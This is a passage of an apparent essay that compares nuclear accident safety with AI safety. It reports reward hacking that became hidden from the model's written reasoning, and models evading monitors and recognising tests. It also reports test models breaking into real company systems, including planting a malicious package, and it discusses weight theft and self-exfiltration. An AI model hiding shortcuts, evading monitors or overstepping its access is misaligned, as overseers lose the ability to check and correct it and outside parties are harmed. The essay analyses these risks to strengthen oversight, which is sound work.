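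Google did something like this by accident in a training run that Dragan and Popa (2026) described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. It applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the figures. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

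If the 26 per cent rise is a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The problem grew by about a quarter during the run, but anyone who judged it by the model's vocabulary would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. The reasoning was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts there at the end. But a developer who saw only the reasoning could not have known what it left out. Google knew because it also examined the solutions.

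The evidence that the penalty caused the silence is fairly good, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. However, the affected run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full-scale model. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

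Written reasoning may become less informative even if every developer follows that rule. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

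Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulations, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful and thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

These findings concern what models can do. As 凤凰网 points out, AISI tested control over reasoning by giving explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Even so, the ability matters to a developer whose safety argument is that a model could not hide its plans if it tried. Such an argument can also be out of date without anyone knowing. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at controlling its reasoning when it came out, before the test that revealed this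 existed.

### The supervisor at Mayak

The people who handled uranium adapted to oversight, although the uranium itself did not. In the Mayak accident of December 1968, a shift supervisor died after trying to bring a tank back under its plutonium limit, apparently before his managers found out. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a death of this kind without naming the accident, but it was probably this one, because they list the supervisor's improvised and unauthorised attempt to correct the excess among the causes of the 1968 accident, and he was the only person who died in it.

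The tank was meant for very dilute water-based solutions. After changes to the pipework, solvent from a nearby research project had been getting in and floating on top. The solvent held roughly a hundred times as much plutonium per litre as the solution underneath. The tank had neutron detectors to monitor its plutonium, but they were near the bottom.

The rules required two more samples to confirm the excess. The supervisor ordered them but did not wait for the results. Removing the solvent, and then moving some of the remaining liquid into the neighbouring tank, would have put the first tank back under its limit. That tank had not started a chain reaction while over its limit, but the vessel he chose for the solvent was the wrong shape for concentrated plutonium, and a chain reaction began as an operator filled it.

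After the evacuation, the radiation control supervisor collected the film badges that recorded each person's dose. The radiation level rose as the two supervisors later approached the room, but the shift supervisor tricked his way in despite an order to stay out. Nobody saw what he did inside, but it caused the largest burst of the night. Solution on the floor suggested that he had tried to move the vessel or empty it down a drain.

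His film badge showed 4.4 millisieverts because he had handed it in before he went back. His actual dose was about 24.5 sieverts, more than 5,000 times as much. Neutrons turn some of the ordinary sodium in blood into radioactive sodium-24, and his blood contained about three times as much sodium-24 as the badly injured operator's.

The case history does not record what the supervisor was thinking, so his fear of management is the reviewers' interpretation. But he clearly got round the sampling rule, a direct order and, perhaps without meaning to, the dose record. All of these relied on his cooperation, unlike the sodium in his blood.

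Physical evidence could also correct an honest account. After the fatal accident at Wood River Junction in 1964, the plant superintendent and a supervisor went back in to drain the tank. Their doses, about 0.6 and 1 gray, were much too high for what they said they had done. A second burst had occurred as the two men were leaving, and nobody had noticed it because the alarm was still sounding from the first.

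Investigators of an AI incident are often in a weaker position, because much of what they read is text that the model itself produced. But some actions leave results that investigators can check. A deleted file is gone no matter what the model writes about it, and Google found the silent shortcuts by looking at the solutions. Such evidence is the closest AI equivalent to the sodium in the supervisor's blood, though it is much less help with a plan that the model has not yet acted on.

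Google's rule about written reasoning follows the same logic as the Los Alamos review's advice on self-reporting, since penalising disclosure leads to less of it. A plant can still discipline someone for an unsafe act it discovers another way, and a developer can still penalise a shortcut it finds in the finished work. This lesson transfers to AI rather well, probably because it does not depend on the properties of nuclear material.

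### Recognition without deceit

A model can recognise a test without trying to deceive the tester. Claude 3 Opus told its testers that it suspected a test, which suggests it was not trying to deceive them. The small models in the June study seem to have relied heavily on page layout to recognise tests.

Heidari and colleagues found further support for an innocent explanation. They examined two Olmo models at several stages of training and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use already existed in the base version, before any training to act as an assistant. A base model learns to predict the next piece of text. Exam questions and casual chats continue in different ways, so telling them apart helps with prediction. The distinction became clearer when the developers trained the models on example answers, then stayed about the same.

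This is a good reply to the claim that evaluation awareness proves bad intentions, but a weaker defense of the tests. Misleading results don't require an intent to deceive. The thermocouples at Windscale gave operators misleading readings, and a test can still mislead when a model innocently takes the scenario for a game. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests, for example, had been told that they were in a simulation. Conclusions such as Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment, which METR accepted only with reservations, depend on how models behave in real situations, whatever the reason for any difference from their behavior in tests.

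A model's intent does affect which remedies will last. If the model only reacts to exam-like formatting, testers can solve much of the problem by making tests look like ordinary work. If it were trying to pass the test, it could look for any remaining differences, and testers would have to keep removing them. None of the three studies measured intent, so they don't show which problem testers face.

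In the meantime, Li and colleagues want developers to publish a recognisability score beside each safety result, so that readers can give less weight to good behaviour in tests that models can easily spot. Nayan and colleagues recommend running each test in matched versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and reporting the gap. Both proposals take little work compared with building the tests, but neither would show how a model behaves in situations that testers have failed to imitate.

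### Readings from inside the model

Another reply is that testers could read the model's internal numbers rather than rely on its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for this. They asked models whether a given prompt came from a test or from real use, and then reworded the prompts. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. But a probe that read the internal numbers, trained on the original wording, still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

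Researchers can also alter the signal, a technique called steering. Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal numbers of several models towards "test", and the models more often mentioned being tested. Nayan and colleagues steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the same way and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "real use" lowered it by up to the same amount. Random pushes had no such effect. This model was more dangerous when its internal state resembled a test, so ordinary testing might have overstated its danger in real use.

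With steering, testers do not have to build a perfectly realistic test. They can suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and check whether it still behaves well. But these probes detect whether a model has registered a test, not whether it is dangerous. The near-perfect result also came from rewordings of one set of questions. Heidari and colleagues got much lower scores when they built a probe from one kind of prompt and tried it on others. Outside evaluators usually cannot see the internal numbers of the leading commercial models, so they would need the developer's permission and help.

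A probe could also lose its value as written reasoning did in Google's training run. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe detected something worrying, training would favour internal states that the probe did not detect. The developer would have to keep the probe out of the training reward and use it only for checking. Nuclear plants never needed such a rule for their detectors. If bonuses depended on radiation readings, some workers might not wear their badges, but the uranium would still emit the same number of neutrons.

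## Whether harm can be kept in one place

Distance, shielding and shorter exposure reduce a nuclear worker's radiation dose even if the worker doesn't trust the detector or no one is measuring the dose. Critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that anything similar would protect people from an AI model whose file anyone can copy. But radioactive material has also spread beyond the site of some accidents.

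### Distance, shielding and time

A small radiation source sends out rays in all directions. At two metres, the rays cross a sphere with four times the surface area of the sphere at one metre, so a person standing there is hit by a quarter as many. At ten metres, the same person is hit by a hundredth as many as at one metre.

Each layer of a shielding material absorbs roughly the same fraction of the gamma rays that reach it as any other layer of the same thickness. Batorshin and Mokrov (2013), in *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident*, report that a metre of clean soil cut the dose rate at Mayak by a factor of 100, so about 15 centimetres would halve it and two metres would cut it by a factor of 10,000.

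Someone who spends half as long near a radioactive source receives half the dose, and the source weakens as its atoms decay. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so after 80 days it has halved ten times and about a thousandth is left. Other substances decay much more slowly, such as strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. More than 99 per cent of it remains after 80 days.

A copied AI model does not weaken with distance or age. Its weights work as well on the other side of the world as in the developer's building, and a copy of a copy is identical to the original. The numbers in the file do not change over time. A model may become less dangerous if defenders fix the software flaws it could exploit, but users may also find ways to get more out of the same file.

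### Why chain reactions in plants stayed local

McLaughlin and colleagues found no significant effects beyond the site in any of the 22 criticality accidents they reviewed. The small quantities involved help explain this. A typical accident of 10¹⁷ fissions splits about 40 micrograms of uranium and releases about as much energy as three quarters of a kilogram of TNT. Most of that energy warms the solution. The burst of radiation ends when the chain reaction does. The reaction leaves little new radioactive material, and most of it stays in the liquid.

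Radiation is a fairly local hazard in accidents like these, but not at plants that built up a large stock of radioactive material and then released it. Mayak deliberately discharged more than 100,000 terabecquerels of waste into the Techa river system between 1949 and 1956, nearly all of it in about two years, and contaminated the whole length of the river, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*.

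Mayak also dumped waste in Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. In 1967 part of the lake dried out, and wind spread sediment from its shore and bed over about 1,800 square kilometres, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*.

### The explosion at Mayak

The waste left after Mayak extracted plutonium was so radioactive that it heated itself. From 1953 the plant kept it in stainless-steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, in underground concrete-lined trenches, and cooled them with water. The designers had left no way to repair the cooling equipment if it broke, according to Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*.

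The waste contained sodium nitrate, which gives off oxygen when it gets hot enough, and sodium acetate, which can burn. Water kept the mixture cool and stable. Batorshin and Mokrov, who worked for the plant's operator, write that in the Kyshtym accident the devices monitoring temperature and water level stopped working, and then the supply of cooling water stopped. The liquid heated up and its water evaporated, leaving dry salts. Later laboratory tests showed that such a mixture ignites at about 340°C. Tank 14 exploded at 4.20 in the afternoon on 29 September 1957.

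Kabakchi and colleagues say a chance spark from a faulty instrument ignited the salts, whereas Batorshin and Mokrov say the salts ignited by themselves. In both accounts, the salts could explode only because the tank had lost its water.

*The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) reports that the explosion threw off a concrete lid weighing about 160 tonnes and destroyed a brick wall 200 metres away, and compares its force to 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT. Kabakchi and colleagues calculated only 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes from the heat that 30 tonnes of the salts could release. The smaller figure fits better with the height of the cloud, which was about one kilometre. Their formula predicts that 4 tonnes would lift debris about 1.1 kilometres and 70 tonnes would lift it about 2 kilometres.

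Nobody died in the explosion, according to Batorshin and Mokrov, but it broke the cooling system for the whole storage complex, so other tanks could have overheated. Workers spread up to a metre and a half of clean soil where they needed to drill, then put water pipes and temperature sensors in the holes. They took two to three months to restore the complex.

### How long the tank had no cooling

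Accounts differ on when the cooling failed. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) puts it on the day of the explosion. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, an essay on the accident's organisational causes, quotes a 2017 paper that dates it to September 1957. *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025) gives the same month.

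According to Kabakchi and colleagues, the plant shut down the tank's heat exchanger in 1956 because of a fault. Its specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, and nobody tried to restore the cooling for over a year. The nuclear historian James Mahaffey, whom the essay also quotes, similarly says that a pipe broke in 1956 and engineers simply turned off the water.

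The cooling must have failed before the day of the explosion. The mix of radioactive substances in the tank implies that the waste was producing roughly 80 kilowatts of heat, enough to evaporate a little under three tonnes of water a day if none of the heat escaped. The tank held 70 to 80 tonnes of waste. If 40 tonnes of that was water, drying it out would have taken about two weeks, so a failure in early September could have caused the explosion.

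A fault lasting many months is still the most likely explanation. It fits Naseer's statement that the cooling had been out of order for "a considerable period of time", and the mistaken calculation explains why nobody acted. But Kabakchi and colleagues were relaying earlier accounts, and Mahaffey may have relied on the same ones.

Tank 14 is unlikely to have gone a year without any cooling, because its 80 kilowatts of heat should have dried it sooner unless much of that heat escaped into the surroundings. Mayak could not treat enough contaminated cooling water, so it had by then switched its tanks to intermittent cooling. Tank 14 probably lost its normal cooling in 1956 and dried out in 1957, when whatever was still removing heat also failed. Some monitoring instruments had also broken, and radiation in the trenches was too strong for anyone to repair them.

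A mistaken calculation apparently contributed to the Kyshtym accident, which the Los Alamos review did not cover because it was a chemical explosion. This limits one of the review's more reassuring findings, that none of its 22 accidents resulted from an analyst's wrong calculation.

### Contamination along the wind

About 90 per cent of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres of the tank. Wind carried the rest north-north-east, and over the next 10 to 12 hours it settled in a long strip. Batorshin and Mokrov give dose rates from three to five days after the explosion. The table converts them to modern units and adds how long a person could have stayed before receiving 10 millisieverts, the most the clean-up managers normally allowed a worker in one go.

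| Place | Distance from the tank | Approximate dose rate per hour | Time to receive 10 millisieverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage complex | 100 metres | 3 sieverts | 12 seconds |
| Plant grounds | 2–3 kilometres | 30 millisieverts | 20 minutes |
| Along the strip | 12–20 kilometres | 3–9 millisieverts | 1–3 hours |
| Ozyorsk, the workers' city | 10–12 kilometres | 0.003 millisieverts | About four months |

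Ozyorsk was closer to the explosion than the villages along the strip, yet its dose rate was at least a thousand times lower. The villagers' radiation came from particles on the ground around them, so it did not fall with the square of their distance from the explosion. Moving a few kilometres sideways, out of the strip, could have helped them more than moving much further along it.

Clean-up crews could still limit their radiation doses with shielding and short shifts. Behind a metre of soil, a worker could have stayed near the tank for about 20 minutes and received the same dose as in 12 seconds without it. Some shifts lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Even so, a few workers received a total of 0.6 to 1.2 sieverts over 1957 and 1958, several times the annual limit of 0.15 sieverts.

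The 300-kilometre strip was 30 to 50 kilometres wide, counting all land with at least 3.7 kilobecquerels of strontium-90 per square metre, twice the background level at the time. About 270,000 people lived there. The authorities decided to move everyone out of a narrower strip, 105 kilometres long and eight or nine wide, where contamination was at least twenty times the 3.7-kilobecquerel threshold.

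People also carried contamination to places outside the wind's path. Workers brought it into Ozyorsk on their shoes and clothes and on the wheels of buses, according to Naseer. The authorities there withdrew contaminated food, clothing, banknotes and coins.

The first 1,383 villagers left only after seven to ten days, although Batorshin and Mokrov call the evacuation prompt. According to Naseer, nobody told these villagers why they had to leave. The remaining evacuations took almost two years. The tooth study puts external doses in the worst-hit villages at 650 to 1,300 milligrays. Ondrejcsik and Vass give a lower average of 520 millisieverts for the most exposed group, including radiation from what people ate and breathed in. Both estimates are several times the 100 millisieverts above which researchers have detected extra cancers.

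Radioactive decay gradually made much of the land usable again. Within two years the shorter-lived substances had largely gone and strontium-90 was the main concern, according to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority. Farmers were using about 82 per cent of the contaminated land by 1982, but about 180 square kilometres near the explosion were still off limits in 2007.

### Finding a release that nobody admits

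Radioactive material leaves evidence wherever it lands. In the 1970s the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev inferred a nuclear disaster in the Urals from contamination data in published studies of lakes, plants and animals. American scientists replied in 1979 that a steam explosion in a waste tank was "most improbable", because engineers could predict the heat and design reliable systems to remove it. *Soviet nuclear disasters* points out that they had assumed the plant would maintain those systems. A Soviet official confirmed the explosion at a news conference in June 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported.

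A later release was much easier to find. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations detected ruthenium-106 across a large part of Europe. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that atmospheric modelling traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Mayak is located. Russian authorities denied that Mayak was involved. No network of sensors could trace a copied AI model in this way.

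### The filters on the Windscale chimneys

Engineers can sometimes build a barrier against a release they hope will never happen. Each of Windscale's two reactors blew about two tons of cooling air a second up a chimney more than 400 feet high. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what would happen if a fire sent radioactive material up the chimney with the air. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, since nobody could filter so much air.

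Price took his worries to a senior colleague, who passed them to Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft. Cockcroft returned from a visit to the United States convinced that the reactors needed filters. By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top instead of in the base. Staff in the office of Sir Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the plants, called the filters "Cockcroft's follies".

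Ten years later, after operators reheated the graphite too soon, Pile No. 1 caught fire. The filters did not prevent two large releases. One cloud drifted north-east, and the other crossed England to western Europe. The filters probably reduced the release by trapping solid particles, but filters of this kind catch vapour much less well than dust, and some of the iodine escaped as vapour. Before using water on the fire, managers had to consider whether it might cause an explosion that would blow out the filters.

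Distance gave limited protection against the iodine, because it settled on grass and passed into the milk of cows that grazed there. Officials first banned milk from 17 farms and later extended the ban. Time gave more protection than distance, because iodine-131 falls to about 7 per cent of its original level in a month. Banning the milk for several weeks therefore prevented most of the dose it could have delivered.

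Price could see that a fire would send radioactive material up the chimney without knowing how likely a fire was. Similarly, AI developers can ask what anyone could do next if a model's weights got out of the building, even before they know how dangerous the model is.

### Stolen and published weights

Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less plutonium remains afterward. Someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. The developer has to detect the copying from records of who opened the file and how much data left the network.

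The size of the model file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying would take more than eleven days and be much easier to notice. Such a limit is somewhat like radiation shielding, which lessens harm by reducing the dose, but a thief who goes unnoticed still eventually gets the whole model.

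Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their model weights. She also warns that a thief could take a model a company uses only internally, and that a sufficiently capable model might copy its own weights out before its training is finished. A company that waits until public release to tighten security may therefore be too late. She wants a government AI project to prepare plans in advance, including one for the theft of its weights.

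Publishing a model is as permanent as having it stolen, although developers often have good reasons to publish. Outside researchers can study a published model closely, and users can run it without sending their data to anyone. But the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a safer new version replaces them only if those people choose to install it. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove a published model's safeguards.

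After the Windscale fire, officials could ban milk from the affected area and wait for the radioactive iodine to decay. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a published model can't contain the harm this way, because the copies could be anywhere and don't decay. The case for a barrier before release is therefore stronger for AI than it was at Windscale. Windscale's filters only had to reduce the amount of radioactive material that escaped, but a single escaped copy of a model can be duplicated any number of times.

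### Break-ins during tests

A model can also affect distant systems while its weights stay in the developer's data centre. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside computer systems.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed its four cases, in which a setup error had connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious software package in a public repository, where strangers could have downloaded it. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

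Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed break-ins by its own model.

In both the setup error in Anthropic's tests and the valve leak at Y-12, people trusted a boundary that was open. The remedies are also similar, since testers can check for themselves that a test network has no route to the internet, much as a plant can check a valve. However, a model with a hacking task may look for a way through the boundary.

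These incidents were easier to contain than a theft of weights would be. If a model is running on its developer's own computers, the developer can end the break-in by stopping the model. The developer must then deal with what the model left behind, such as a malicious package or stolen passwords, and that may involve companies that never agreed to take part in a test. The Kyshtym accident was similar but much larger. The explosion was over in moments, but the clean-up took years because the radioactive material had landed on other people's land.

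The incidents are good evidence that isolation can fail at several leading companies. They are weaker evidence of how often it fails, because the same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases.

### Chips and data centres

The computers that train the largest models do not spread as easily as software. Hatz describes proposals that treat advanced chips as the counterpart of plutonium and enriched uranium. Under one of them, "Chips for Peace", participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly limit other countries' access to chips and other essential inputs.

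A government could plausibly find, inspect and guard the building where a large AI model is trained, because training uses so much hardware and electricity. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, such a run would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips might draw around 40 megawatts of power.

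Another proposal in Hatz's review relies on data centres having fixed locations. The proposal is that rival states could deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Whatever its dangers, states could not attempt this strategy against software alone.

Chips are still a less dependable control point than fissile material. They emit no telltale radiation, and businesses buy them for many ordinary purposes. The number of calculations needed for a given ability also falls as developers find more efficient methods. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some companies therefore use "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more hardware, to decide when to test their models. A legal limit based only on the number of calculations would gradually let more capable models through.

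Restricting chips would also be politically difficult. It would depend on a group of technologically advanced countries, and critics say this could widen the gap between them and everyone else. They make the same complaint about the nuclear system.

Chip controls are weakest once someone else has the weights. The terabyte-sized model described earlier would fit on ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, a few thousand times fewer chips than the training run needed. Ten chips can sit in an ordinary office. They could not run the model for millions of users or operate a very large team of agents, so large-scale use would still need a data centre that someone could find. But ten chips might be enough for a person who wanted help with one cyberattack or one dangerous experiment.

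Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends exploring controls built into chips, mainly so that countries can check whether others are keeping an agreement. In principle, these controls could apply even to a stolen model, since every copy needs hardware to run on, but they would not affect chips that people already own.

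## Whether safeguards can fail independently

No safeguard on an AI model is reliable enough to depend on alone, and neither were the people who handled plutonium. Nuclear engineers guarded against human error by building vessels in which most mistakes could not start a chain reaction, and by adding safeguards so that several would have to fail before anyone was harmed. AI developers rely mostly on adding safeguards, which gives much less protection if one cause can defeat several of them.

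### Designing the hazard out

Favourable geometry works because neutrons escape more easily from thin shapes. In the 1958 stirrer accident at Los Alamos, the plutonium solution formed a layer about a fifth as deep as it was wide. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that this layer needed about 3.5 times as much plutonium to go critical as a sphere of the same solution.

In the telephone mix-up at Mayak in 1965, a wrong label led an operator to load about 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a wide vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms. A wrong label matters much less if the vessel has favourable geometry, meaning a shape that keeps it safe even when it is full. Over the next two to three years, Mayak replaced about 94 per cent of the process equipment there with such vessels, as part of the wider change in Russian plants.

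Workers can bypass a vessel shaped to prevent a chain reaction by putting the solution in a different one. In September 1999, three workers at the JCO fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were supposed to put uranium solution into columns with a safe shape. The columns' drain tap was only about ten centimetres above the floor, so it was hard to fill containers from it. The workers used a wide vessel instead, and a chain reaction started as they poured in the seventh batch. The reaction went on for nearly twenty hours, and two of the workers died. The 45 litres in the vessel would have been far from critical in the columns.

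JCO's staff and the regulator believed that a criticality accident was not a credible risk at the plant. As a result, nobody properly reviewed the procedures or the equipment layout, and the company had not prepared to respond to such an accident. One mistaken belief had weakened several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

This can happen even when the physics is good. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an electrical fault in 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium escaped much faster than in the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

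### The double contingency principle

Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Criticality engineers use a specific version called the double contingency principle. Under the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-8.1, it should take at least two unlikely and independent mishaps, in effect at the same time, to start a chain reaction. For example, a tank might go critical only if an operator added a double batch and an unrelated leak let in water.

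ANS (2026) explains in a reply to an inquiry that double contingency is a recommended practice, while keeping k below 1 in normal and all credible abnormal conditions is a requirement. American regulations require double contingency for new facilities and processes, according to guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A design in which a single unlikely change could cause a criticality accident is acceptable where shielding and confinement would keep the dose to anyone outside below 0.1 sieverts, although ANS wants few such designs.

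Independence is the hardest part of the principle to satisfy. *An Overview of the 2014 Revision of ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014* notes that one abnormal condition can alter several process conditions at once, so engineers cannot apply the principle everywhere. For example, a flood might dilute a solution and also surround its vessel with water, which reflects neutrons. Plants have also overstated their protection. NRC's *NMSS-0021* reports that inspectors at American uranium enrichment plants found staff counting an "unlikely event" as one of the two changes without any specific controls to make it unlikely.

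### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 times, or once in a million.

If each of three safeguards fails once in 100 times, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that defeats all three, then all three fail together about once in 1,000 times. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million times, so they hardly affect the total.

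Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor. It is the proportion of a safeguard's failures whose cause takes out the others too. If p is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the beta factor, the chance that all three fail is βp + ((1 − β)p)³. With p at one in 100, the results are:

| Beta factor | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | About 1 in 500,000 |
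| 0.01 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

With a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would achieve almost nothing, whereas removing nine tenths of the shared failures would make the system about ten times safer. If a developer multiplied the failure rates of three safeguards and got one in a million, the true rate would be twice that even if only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause. Ruling out such a small share would take an enormous number of tests.

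The formula is a simplification, since a real cause might defeat two safeguards and leave the third working. But whatever the details, once there are several fairly good safeguards, the risk depends largely on what they have in common.

### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven methods for aligning AI against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see which methods would fail together. If ten methods each had a one in ten chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion if the failures were independent, but one in ten if the methods always failed together.

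Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In another, an AI model gives the ratings. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that five of the seven conditions could defeat all three methods:

- The model's abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
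- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

The three methods can fail under the same conditions, with one exception. Collusion between AI systems could defeat the two methods that involve several AI systems, but not the one that relies on human ratings. Using all three would therefore give a developer far less protection than three independent methods would. Tests can also share a weakness, because a model that recognises one evaluation may recognise the rest.

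Dung and Mai found a more promising pair of techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the numbers inside an AI system that correspond to a concept such as honesty and adjust them. They judge that only the last condition in the list would clearly cause both techniques to fail. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice, or whether developers could combine the two.

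Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is a reasoned guess, and it is not always consistent. In their table, they rate iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they suggest it may be prone to both. The table's ticks and crosses also cannot be used to estimate a beta factor, which requires counting failures.

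### Programs with the same bug

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. A system that runs several versions and takes a majority vote relies on different programmers making different mistakes. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

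Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They made 69 attempts at the program, using 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 trial cases and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

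Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake, which appeared in programs in all three languages. To meet the specification, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, thin triangle a much smaller circle can contain them. The researchers could compare 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

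Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Part of that gain came from outvoting one program that had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Leaving it out would have cut the single-program average to about 173 without any voting. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, so voting did almost nothing when two members of a group shared the bug.

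In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. After they discarded solutions that failed basic tests, a single solution passed every further test 88 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91 per cent of the time. This improvement was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share was 24 per cent.

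Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the language made only a little. Using different models helped most. The failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which are often where an engineer wants a backup.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. But Goel and colleagues, cited in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), found that models' errors become more alike as their abilities grow.

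### Models that check other models

Ghanem writes about companies that use one family of models to write software, check it and attack it in search of flaws. A flaw escapes if the builder makes it and the checker misses it. If b is the builder's chance of making a flaw in a given task and t is the checker's chance of missing it, the average chance of escape across tasks is the average of b times the average of t, plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker.

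Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 2 per cent of easy tasks and 18 per cent of hard ones, and the checker misses flaws at the same rates. Each fails 10 per cent of the time on average, so independence predicts that 1 per cent of tasks will end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 1.64 per cent, the average of 0.04 per cent for easy tasks and 3.24 per cent for hard ones, even though the builder and the checker share nothing except the difficulty of the work. Ghanem expects shared training to make the overlap worse, but notes that nobody has yet measured this overlap across building, checking and attacking together.

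*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the closest measurement, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Four AI models judged the actions, as did a simple filter with 174 rules for detecting suspicious text patterns.

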